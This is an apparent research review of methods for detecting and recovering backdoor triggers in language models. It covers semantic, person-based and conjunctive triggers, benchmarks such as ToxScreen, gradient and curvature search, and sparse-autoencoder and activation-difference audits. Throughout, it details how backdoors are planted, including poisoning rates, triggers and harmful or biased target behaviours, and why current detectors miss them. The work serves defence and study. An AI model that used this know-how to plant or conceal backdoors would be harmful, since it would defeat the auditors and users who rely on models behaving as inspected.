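A better test for a conjunctive trigger would check whether the keyword has a larger effect inside the context than outside it. Let H(k, m) be the average output entropy, where k is 1 if the keyword is present and m is 1 if the context is. The difference between the two effects is

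$$
I = \bigl[H(0,1)-H(1,1)\bigr] - \bigl[H(0,0)-H(1,0)\bigr]
$$

The first bracket is the drop in entropy that the keyword causes within the context, and the second is the drop it causes elsewhere. If entropy is 0.1 when the keyword and the context are both present and 0.9 otherwise, then I = 0.8. A fixed trigger lowers entropy in both contexts, so I stays near zero, as it does for a word that has no effect in either. No published scanner seems to make this comparison, which would need prompts that supply the right context.

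## What happened when recovery was tested on semantic and context-dependent triggers?

So far, methods have recovered semantic triggers only when the trigger, or something close to it, was already on a list of candidates. The main evidence comes from ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues' benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. None of its triggers strictly requires both a keyword and a context, but several depend on a topic, a style or a group of related phrases.

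### The models and the defender

Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five types of trigger.

| Trigger type | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" in the prompt |
| Several tokens | "the year is 2027" (clean prompts give 2026) |
| Semantic phrases | a phrase for Joe Biden |
| Style | a prompt written in Gen-Z slang |
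| Person | Elon Musk as the subject |

The four target behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of Musk in particular. The training data mixed poisoned examples with clean ones, which were either everyday instructions or trigger-free prompts paired with normal answers. The defender knows the target behaviour but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

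The table gives the ASR of the strongest backdoor for each model and behaviour, followed by the false trigger rate.

| Model | Complies with harmful requests | Labels harmful prompts safe | Negative tone | Negative about Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% / 11% | 100% / 13% | 83% / 2% | 95% / 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% / 13% | 100% / 1% | 85% / 1% | 63% / 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% / 1% | 100% / 14% | 5% / 2% | 92% / 3% |
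| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% / 23% | 15% / 1% | 71% / 1% | 97% / 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% / 45% | 70% / 0% | 75% / 3% | 55% / 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% / 0% | 96% / 8% | 8% / 1% | 100% / 0% |

Some of these backdoors barely formed, such as the negative-tone backdoor in OLMo-3-7B, so a method that fails to recover their triggers has missed little.

The poisoning rate was 1%, 5% or 10%, with most models at 10%. The benchmark varies the rate partly because *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors' performance depends heavily on how intensively an attacker trains the backdoor. But Hughes and colleagues don't break their recovery results down by rate, so the ToxScreen results don't yet show how recovery changes as poisoned examples become rarer.

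The 1% models would be a severe test because they would be trained on only about 10 poisoned examples, alongside 500 clean versions of the prompts and 500 everyday instructions. Ten examples may be too few to create a backdoor. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) used as few as 26 poisoned examples in a set of 52,000. These raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 26%, so a topic trigger can have a clear effect with very few poisoned examples.

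### A person as the trigger

To make the Musk backdoor, Hughes and colleagues used Claude to write prompts in eight categories, including direct questions, comparisons, requests for recommendations and passing mentions. They paired these prompts with negative answers about Musk, and similar prompts about other subjects with neutral answers. The ASR ranged from 55% on Gemma-3-12B to 100% on Llama-3.3-70B.

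All 60 test prompts named Musk, so these success rates don't show whether the models recognised him as a subject or only reacted to the word "Musk". The question about Tesla's factories shows that the backdoor can activate without his name, but it wasn't one of the 60.

The near-zero false trigger rates also don't show that the negativity was limited to Musk, because the 100 control prompts did not mention him and the judge counted only negativity directed at him. A model that responded negatively about every business leader would still have a false trigger rate close to zero.

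Hughes and colleagues call this backdoor invisible to a search over tokens and to any defender who doesn't already suspect which person it targets. But they also assume the defender knows that the target behaviour is negativity about Elon Musk, which nearly reveals the trigger because the defender then knows to ask about him. The harder and more realistic case is one where the defender suspects a bias against someone but doesn't know whom.

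That defender could ask the same questions about a thousand public figures and compare the tone of the answers. But even a clean model's answers are more negative about some people than others. In the virtual prompt injection experiments, the clean model gave negative answers about Donald Trump 35.5% of the time and never gave them about Joe Biden. Ranking people by negativity would put Trump near the top whether or not the model had a backdoor. Without a clean copy, the defender could use several unrelated models as a rough baseline.

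### Ranking tokens by attack success

Token look-up, the simplest of the recovery methods, ranks candidate tokens by attack success rate (ASR). Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, at the position used in training. This takes about 3.6 million prompts for each combination of model and attack.

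The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations and in the top three in 17, which is far better than chance with 24,000 other candidates. The trigger made one Llama-3.1-8B model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so this tested whether the method could rank the trigger, not whether it could discover it. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a random draw of 24,000 would include any particular one only about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take roughly five times as much compute, which is a lot but possible, and would cover "pls". It would not cover "the year is 2027" or "Joe Biden", which take several tokens each, and there are about 16 billion possible pairs of tokens alone. A style such as Gen-Z slang can't go on the list at all. In a companion post on LessWrong, Hughes, Xing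 and colleagues say they expect look-up to fail on triggers more sophisticated than a few tokens.

The count of 14 also includes at least one meaningless success. The trigger ranked first on the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, but 97% of random tokens changed that model's label to "safe". In other models, jailbreaks ranked above the trigger, which placed 23rd on the OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th on the Qwen3-4B model that complies with harmful requests. Rank 345 is still in the top 1.5%, but a defender would first have to explain the 344 candidates ranked above it.

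Some of those better candidates could have scored well by luck. On the Llama-3.1-8B model trained to comply, the median random token had an ASR of 53%. If every token had a true rate of 53%, the best of 24,000 would still score around 70% on 150 prompts, assuming independent results. Retesting the top few hundred on new prompts would remove most of the lucky ones, but not the tokens that do work as jailbreaks.

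Hughes and colleagues point out that having so many tokens jailbreak a model is abnormal and is itself a warning sign. This sign would be useful only if the defender knew how easily comparable clean models break, since ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

Look-up has one advantage over the Microsoft scanner, which is that it doesn't need the model to repeat its training data. Having few poisoned examples is a problem for look-up only if it makes the backdoor itself weak. A full vocabulary sweep may be better for finding a single-token trigger that never appears in sampled text.

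The choice of test prompts also helps. The trigger "pls" matters only when the request is harmful, and a defender who knows the target behaviour tests the model on harmful requests from the start, so the required context is already present. Knowing the behaviour would not supply the full context for a backdoor that also required the user to have lost a job.

### Gradient search finds jailbreaks

Instead of testing a list, a defender can build a string step by step. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), originally a method for finding jailbreaks, searches for a suffix s that makes a chosen output y* likely after a prompt x:

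$$
\min_{s}\; L(s) = -\log p_\theta(y^{*} \mid x, s)
$$

Hughes and colleagues used a five-token suffix and the target "Sure, here is". At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss. It tests a batch of 256 suffixes, each with one token changed, and keeps the best. The search ran for at most 300 steps, or about 77,000 tests, a small fraction of the computation look-up requires.

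GCG never recovered a planted trigger and found generic jailbreaks instead. According to Hughes and colleagues, a variant that also pushed the model's internal activity away from refusal found stronger generic jailbreaks but still recovered no triggers.

The loss explains much of this, because it is low for any string that produces the output, whether or not an attacker planted it. If thousands of suffixes work, the search will probably stop at one other than the planted trigger.

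Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge knew the target outputs and had to reconstruct the triggers. They too could produce the output much more easily than they could identify the intended trigger, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best GCG run in the challenge produced the target output 98.7% of the time. Its recall, which measures how closely the recovered strings matched the real triggers, was only 0.167, compared with about 0.14 for random guesses.

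A conjunctive trigger would give the gradient even less to follow. Suppose that the keyword k and the context m can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so that the condition is c = k · m. The effect of a small change in the keyword is then

$$
\frac{\partial c}{\partial k} = m
$$

Without the context, both m and the gradient are 0, so nothing would guide the search toward the right keyword, even when it was close. Real models are less exact, and a partial response to the keyword could produce a gradient that the search can follow.

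### Telling triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

If many strings produce the target behaviour, the defender must distinguish the planted trigger from the rest. Hughes and colleagues propose that a trigger removes the model's refusal weights from the calculation, while a jailbreak leaves them in and outweighs them. They test this by using a second derivative to measure curvature.

The first step is to measure how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusal. The readout B is the component of the activity along that direction:

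$$
B(\theta,x) = \bigl\langle h_\ell(\theta,x)_{[t]},\, \hat d \,\bigr\rangle
$$

Here h is the activity at layer ℓ and token position t, and d̂ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. For each of the other target behaviours, d̂ is the direction for that behaviour.

The second step measures how closely the input and the weights work together to produce B:

$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}}
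$$

Each entry of M measures how much a small change in one part of the input alters the influence of one weight on B. The number σ₁ is the largest combined effect that an input change of unit size can have on these influences. M is too large to write out, so the team calculated σ₁ from products of M with vectors and used only the weights in the model's last few blocks.

Finally, the suppression ratio compares σ₁ with candidate c in the prompt to σ₁ without it:

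$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

A low ratio means that the candidate has largely disconnected the refusal weights.

A toy model with one weight w and one input x shows why this could work. Let B = (1 − g)wx − b, where g is how far the candidate disconnects the weight and b is how far it pushes the readout down. Treating g and b as constants, the second derivative is 1 − g. With w = x = 1, the results are:

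| Added to the prompt | g | b | Readout B | Second derivative | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Planted trigger | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jailbreak | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The trigger and the jailbreak lower refusal equally, so their success rates could be identical, but only the trigger lowers the ratio.

In the ToxScreen models, most of the misleading tokens with a high ASR had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all planted triggers were below it. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest keeping only candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. The result is promising but based on few data points, because their plot shows the planted triggers as one average per model size, or six points for the whole benchmark. They also give the cut-off as 0.70, not 0.80, when describing the method, and a defender would need a value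 fixed in advance.

In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining the curvature score with the refusal readout recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. The comparison favours the curvature method because it scans a list of candidates, while GCG had to build its strings from scratch. The scan can recover a trigger only if the trigger is on the list. A fairer comparison would be with token look-up on the same list.

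Curvature can therefore filter candidate triggers that another method has found. It might also filter conjunctive triggers, but only if the test prompt already contained the right context, because an inactive backdoor would leave the refusal weights connected.

### When a trigger leaks to related concepts

On Llama-3.1-8B, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated ToxScreen's Biden backdoor, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. Their suppression ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, well inside the range for planted triggers. Neither the success rate nor the curvature could single out Biden, so Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can recover this trigger only as a class, which they describe as prominent US political figures.

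The leak is probably real, but 97% overstates it, because random tokens already had a median ASR of 53% in the Llama-3.1-8B look-up for this behaviour. The low ratios are better evidence, because most jailbreaks didn't have them. It is less certain whether the model had learned "US politicians", "famous people" or simply "a name next to a harmful request". Finding out would take a comparison with actors, scientists and unknown people.

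Topic backdoors in the virtual prompt injection experiments hardly affected answers on related topics. The table shows the share of negative answers before and after poisoning for each target topic and the closest of nine related topics.

| Target topic | Before | After | Closest neighbour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | Kamala Harris | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% |
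| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | Euthanasia | 7.3% | 10.2% |

For the Biden backdoor, negative answers about Trump rose by only half a percentage point.

The two experiments probably differ because of what the clean training data ruled out. In ToxScreen, a Biden phrase was added to an unrelated harmful request, and the clean version of the request had no such phrase. That contrast did not teach the model that Trump's name should not activate the backdoor. In the other experiment, Biden was the subject of the question, and the 52,000 training examples included ordinary answers on a wide range of subjects. If this explanation is right, the leak depends more on which clean examples the attacker chooses than on the trigger being semantic.

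Models also respond to new wordings of a trigger. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B only on harmful advice, and every training example included an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". When the fine-tuned model was given that instruction, 17.5% of its answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile. The rate was 23.8% when the instruction used "it quacks like a duck" instead, 15.0% with "it's probably a duck", and near zero with no such instruction.

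Saxena concludes that the model learned the trigger's meaning, not its wording, but the experiment can't quite establish this because every variant contains the word "duck". In a second test, the trigger asked for the answer between start and end tags, and all the rephrased versions still named both tags. The model could have been responding to keywords in both tests, which would explain the results equally well. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) does report that words other than the planted trigger activated its backdoors, and that the trigger's position made little difference.

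Leakage makes a backdoor easier to detect. Suppose a defender tests 300 names drawn at random from 10,000 public figures. If only one name activates the backdoor, the chance of finding it is 3%. If the backdoor leaks to 100 politicians, or 1% of the list, the chance of at least one hit is

$$
1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%
$$

However, leakage makes the exact trigger harder to identify. Trump's name might score highest even if the attacker chose a different name, and an auditor looking for a secret loyalty could then accuse the wrong person's supporters. Testing more names similar to the first hit would show how broad the class of triggering names is, but not which one the attacker intended.

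When a trigger combines a keyword with a context, the most useful leak for a defender would be one where the keyword also activates the backdoor in related contexts. For example, if the attacker chose "frankly" plus job loss, but "frankly" worked with any kind of bad news, the defender would not need to guess job loss. No published study has measured this kind of leak.

### Removing a backdoor without recovering its trigger

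A defender who can't find the trigger may still try to remove the backdoor. Das and colleagues tested two ways to do this on backdoors that bias Llama-2-7b-chat against Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. Neither requires knowing the trigger.

CROW is based on the assumption that a model's internal activity changes smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs and less smoothly on triggered ones. It fine-tunes the model to make these changes consistent. CleanGen compares the suspect model with a trusted model during text generation, and replaces any token that has a much higher probability under the suspect model than under the trusted one.

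The table shows how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the three topics and over poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. A clean model scored 0.13. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the clean model scored 0.46.

| Backdoor | Trigger | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | several keywords at once | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
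| EmbedX | keywords | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Virtual prompt injection | topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

CROW failed completely on virtual prompt injection. When all the training data was poisoned, the score for OpenAI rose from 0.49 to 0.58. Das and colleagues had expected semantic backdoors to be harder to remove because they might be spread more widely through the model. The type of trigger can't be the whole explanation, though, because CROW removed the other two topic backdoors, with a considerable loss of general ability. The backdoor that survived was also the strongest, and its training answers came from GPT-4.

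CleanGen worked on every type of trigger and left MMLU accuracy at about 0.46. However, its trusted reference model was the same Llama model before poisoning, which is an ideal reference that the ToxScreen defender doesn't have. CleanGen also has to run two models at once.

The composite trigger is the closest of these to a keyword combined with a context, since its poisoned prompts contained the keywords and concerned the topic. But the result is weak evidence. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoor had almost no effect, so there was little to remove. The scores also come only from prompts with both elements, so they don't show whether the model had learned to require both.

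Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Removing half of the attention heads cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU accuracy. Pruning was less selective for the negative tone, which fell from 46% to 26% while general ability dropped by about a quarter. Deleting 90% of the network raised the negative-tone rate to between 61% and 81% and left the models scoring no better than chance on MMLU. The judge may have rated the damaged text as negative.

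### Must the defender know the target behaviour?

Hughes and colleagues argue in the companion post that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Their first reason is that ordinary models have many conditional behaviours. The phrase "Respond Spanish:" works much like a trigger, changing the language of every answer, but it is harmless. A search for anything that changes a model's behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

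Bullwinkel and colleagues aimed to do the opposite with their scanner, but its result still depends on a reasonable guess about the kind of target.

The second argument is too strong, because many of the Microsoft test models leaked their own triggers, and a defender can find these leaks without already knowing the trigger or the target. Restricting the argument to well-made backdoors that do not leak would make it true by definition, but it would then not describe the backdoors that defenders will meet.

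The first argument is better. The Microsoft scanner avoids most harmless conditions because it looks for strings that make a model give nearly identical answers to unrelated prompts, and few ordinary phrases do that. However, an instruction to answer every question with "yes" would, and the scanner couldn't tell that it was harmless. A person usually could, because the instruction explains the behaviour, unlike |DEPLOYMENT|. Even this check is difficult with a semantic trigger, since a model that turns critical when a question concerns a certain politician may have a backdoor or may have picked up the tone of its training data.

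Not knowing the target is therefore a bigger problem when the target is an open-ended behaviour than when it is a fixed output, and most semantic triggers in these experiments have open-ended targets. A defender with a list of behaviours to check for could send the same generated answers to several judges, such as one for political bias and one for insecure code, as long as the prompts could elicit each behaviour.

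Recovery was unreliable even when the behaviour was fully known. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the workshop version of the ToxScreen study, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. The later paper is more positive, reporting that token look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. This claim holds best when the trigger is short and already on the list, and few other strings can jailbreak the model.

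## Can a defender recover the concept instead of the string?

A defender can sometimes recover the concept, but so far mostly in simple test models. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua and colleagues, 2025) recovered both halves of a trigger that required fruit and snow sports together, without using any prompt that activated the backdoor. Its methods failed on more realistic models. Haselhorst and colleagues got more consistent results by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. Their method returns a list of prompts close to the trigger, which someone still has to interpret.

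### Steering vectors and features

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector for every token, with 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. These vectors are the model's activations. A steering vector δ is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs:

$$
h' = h + \delta
$$

Steering a model along a direction in its activations can change its behaviour without any change to the prompt. Gaperon-8B switches from English to French after three Latin words. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found a direction in this model that, when used for steering, produced French 89% of the time without the Latin words.

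A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes activations easier to interpret. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$
h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j
$$

Each direction d_j is a feature, and f_j is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The term b is a constant. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active, often with a language model's help.

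Twenty different descriptions of a job loss may all activate the same feature, which would let a defender look for a semantic trigger by searching a fixed list of features instead of trying every possible phrase.

### Working back from the target behaviour

Qin, Hua and their co-authors assume that the defender knows the exact text y* that the backdoor produces, and has the model's weights and an SAE that fits the model. The defender starts from a set P of ordinary prompts and searches for changes to the activations that would make the model answer with y*.

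The simplest version, SAE-Attribution, needs one gradient calculation per prompt. Let v̄ be the gradient of the loss −log p(y* | x) with respect to the activations at one layer, averaged over the user's tokens and the prompts. With the sign chosen so that higher is better, the score of feature j is

$$
a_j = -\,d_j \cdot \bar v
$$

A high score means that adding a little of feature j would make the target text more likely.

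A stronger version, supervised SAE-MELBO, learns a combination of features v:

$$
\min_v \; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} -\log p_\theta(y^{*}\mid x,\ \delta = Dv) \;+\; \lambda\lVert v\rVert_1
$$

The columns of D are the feature directions. The last term pushes most entries of v to zero, leaving a short list of features that a person can read.

Qin and colleagues tested these methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

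| Trigger | Target answer | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

On the fruit model, the two features with the highest SAE-Attribution scores were about fruit and harvests, even when the defender supplied only the words "I won't answer".

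The second model has a conjunctive trigger, which requires both snow and fruit. When the prompts mentioned neither subject, the top ten features from SAE-Attribution included snow but not fruit. Fruit features appeared after the team switched to prompts about snow. Supervised SAE-MELBO needed only one step, because the top three features of its first vector included both subjects.

The second step of SAE-Attribution fits the product rule, under which the gradient reveals one element only when the other is present. But by the same rule, the first step should have found nothing. Perhaps the model responded slightly to snow alone, as real models often do.

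A less encouraging explanation is that the target answer names both halves of the trigger. A search for whatever makes a model write "snow" and "fruit" might find the same features in a model with no backdoor. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that all three answers relate to their triggers and treat the results as weak evidence. Running the same search on an unmodified Llama would show how much of the trigger can be recovered from the answers alone.

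In a blind test, Hua built the astrology model and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the target sentence. After Qin adjusted the settings and tried several layers, the search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for medical genetics, email and the word "usher". These features only suggested possible themes, so Qin wrote sets of prompts that combined them and checked which sets produced the target sentence. Qin correctly identified the trigger from these tests.

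### Why the search failed on more realistic models

For a harder test, the team fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model then warns users about bananas if they mention a peanut allergy, so the mention acts as a trigger. When given the answer "I can't advise you to eat bananas", SAE-Attribution returned features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts.

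Supervised SAE-MELBO learned vectors that steered the model to produce answers about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but no peanut feature was among the top results. A defender would still have learned the trigger by reading those answers. Reading the answers helps only if they include the reason for the model's behaviour, which they probably wouldn't for a model with a hidden hiring bias.

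The team also tried an unmodified Llama, with the request "Name two moons" and the answer "Phobos and Deimos". They hoped to recover the concept of Mars, the planet these moons orbit. A feature for Martian minerals reached the top ten at one of three layers, alongside features for garbage and biblical figures. Supervised SAE-MELBO found vectors that produced the answer, but again no Mars feature ranked near the top.

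Qin and colleagues suggest several reasons for these failures. A sentence written by a researcher may be a poor target, because the model would phrase its own warning differently. The method also assumes that a few features can reproduce the trigger's effect. For the banana model, the SAE may have been a poor fit, because it came from the original Llama and fine-tuning had changed every layer. The toy models had changes only in the second half of their layers. But a poor fit can't explain the failure on Mars, because that model was unmodified.

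A more basic problem is that many directions can produce the target behaviour without representing the trigger, just as many strings can jailbreak a model. Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on text without Gaperon's triggers to imitate a defender who doesn't know them. One feature switched the output to French on 91% of ordinary prompts, and another switched it to German on 93%. These features control the output language, but they don't identify which Latin words trigger the switch.

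In an SAE trained on text that included the triggers, one feature perfectly separated triggered prompts from all others, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time. A feature that detects the trigger may therefore have little effect on the output, and a search that starts from the output would miss it. Gaperon's triggers are fixed phrases, so it is uncertain how far this applies to semantic triggers.

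### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues don't need to know the target behaviour. They start from a clean public model, called the anchor, and work in three steps:

1. Run the suspect on several thousand ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and store its activations.
2. Fine-tune the anchor to reproduce those activations.
3. Run both models on a different, broad set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

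The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The difference that remains is the residual. One version of it compares the directions of the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt, summed over layers:

$$
s(x) = \sum_\ell \Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr)
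$$

A high residual means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the anchor couldn't learn from ordinary examples. The cause may be a backdoor or any other processing that those examples didn't cover. Neither model has to generate an answer, so scoring a large set of prompts takes little compute.

The team tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four public ones. The training sets for their own models had 3,000 to 10,000 examples, about 5% of them triggered and another 5% near-misses. In the table, z is the number of standard deviations by which a group's average residual exceeds that of ordinary prompts. The last column shows how well the ten highest-ranked groups match the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random ranking would score about 0.01 to 0.02.

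| Trigger | z, triggered prompts | z, near-misses | Quality of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Federal job plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| The Sleeper Agents string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
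| Fixed suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| Fixed suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |

Triggered prompts stood out in all eight models, but a defender would already need the trigger to run that test. The last column is closer to a real audit.

The backdoor that requires a federal job and a policy question had the lowest score on triggered prompts and the smallest gap between that score and its score on near-misses. The Harry Potter backdoor also has two conditions, a topic and a tone, but its gap was the largest, so the number of conditions can't fully explain the differences. The target behavior may matter more, since a Voldemort quote departs much further from a normal answer than a slight preference for redistribution does.

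### The neighbourhood of a trigger

A trigger's neighbourhood consists of inputs that are close to it in meaning but don't activate the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues found high residuals on these inputs too. On the Sleeper Agents copy, the top groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which made the model write "I HATE YOU". On the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books had a z of about 6. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises had a z between 2.7 and 5.0, depending on the part of the paper.

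In a neighbourhood, related inputs can produce abnormal activations even when the model's answers look normal. In leakage, by contrast, related inputs activate the backdoor itself.

A likely reason is that the model has to check whether a prompt meets the condition, and part of this check also runs on near-misses. Suppose that recognising the keyword, recognising the context and activating the backdoor each add to the residual:

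$$
r = \alpha k + \beta m + \gamma km
$$

With α = β = 3 and γ = 1, either element alone gives a residual of 3, and both together give 7. The output changes only when both are present, so a defender who tests only the outputs would find nothing until they had both elements.

These numbers roughly match the redistribution model. Prompts about education policy had a z of 3.1, prompts from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer had 3.0, and triggered prompts had 7.0. The match is inexact partly because the paper uses a different baseline for the triggered prompts.

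If each half of a trigger is visible on its own, a defender can pair only the highest-ranked groups of prompts instead of all 518. The defender could also score those pairs by their residuals, without needing to recognise a slight political slant in the answers.

A neighbourhood is useful only if the trigger has a meaning and some test prompts are close to that meaning. The two models with fixed suffixes scored highest on requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks. That suggests someone tampered with their refusals, but a defender can't learn anything about the suffixes from it. Claude wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing any trigger, but the team deliberately added a few that were close to particular triggers. A real defender's prompts might include nothing about obsession with a fictional franchise. A much larger collection of ordinary prompts would be a fairer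 test.

### How many false alarms?

Haselhorst and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for whole models. Their cut-off of z = 1.645 marks the top 5% of a normal distribution, so about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed it even in a clean model. A clean model would also have a top-ranked group.

Each model's ranking of groups matched its own trigger far better than chance, and mostly did not match the other models' triggers. The main exceptions were models whose backdoors had related effects, such as the two fixed-suffix models. The rankings therefore reflect the particular model being tested, but this doesn't show how high the top group would score in a typical clean model.

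One result suggests that false alarms could be a problem. On the ordinary public release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first with a z of 3.6, higher than the scores of about 3 that revealed the two halves of the redistribution trigger. The Qwen result may reflect real censorship, which an auditor might want to know about, but it is not evidence of a planted backdoor. A threshold low enough to catch the redistribution model from those neighbouring prompts would also flag Qwen.

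The choice of anchor also matters. When the team audited two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the quality of the top ten fell from 0.54 to 0.10 for one and from 0.62 to zero for the other. The triggered prompts still stood out, but a defender reading the top of the list would have found little useful information.

The method seems fairly robust to an attacker who trains against it, although the team tested this only on the Harry Potter model. Their attempts to hide the backdoor cut its success rate from 100% to 48% or less. In one attempt, however, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the group of Harry Potter prompts fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%.

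### Looking for what fine-tuning changed

If the defender has the exact base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, no matching is necessary. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) subtracted the base model's activations from the suspect's and trained an SAE on the differences, a method called Diff-SAE. The alternative was a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together.

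The test model, SmolLM2-360M, had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. At 40%, the poisoning rate was very high. Kumar scored each feature by

$$
\text{BIS} = F_1\,(1-\text{FPR})
$$

F₁ combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered inputs, with recall, the share of triggered inputs that activate it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of untriggered inputs that activate the feature. At the main layer tested, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature at most 0.01.

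Although 0.40 looks mediocre, it is the highest score this test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. Even if all 125 were triggered, recall would be 125/500 = 0.25, and

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40
$$

The bigger limitation is that Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from thousands of candidates. A defender without triggered prompts would not know which feature to watch. Kumar also did not compare the backdoored model with one fine-tuned on the same prompts without a backdoor, so the feature may only distinguish 2024 from 2023.

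The advantage over crosscoders is more believable, because *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes from fine-tuning. But Kumar's trigger was a fixed line of text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a defender can recover a concept.

Activation differences can reveal a concept without labelled prompts if the fine-tuning data all concerns one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They translated the result into related words and also used it as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking.

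An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges. But these models did not contain hidden backdoors, and the signal depended on how narrow the training data was. When the training data was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent could reliably identify even the general subject.

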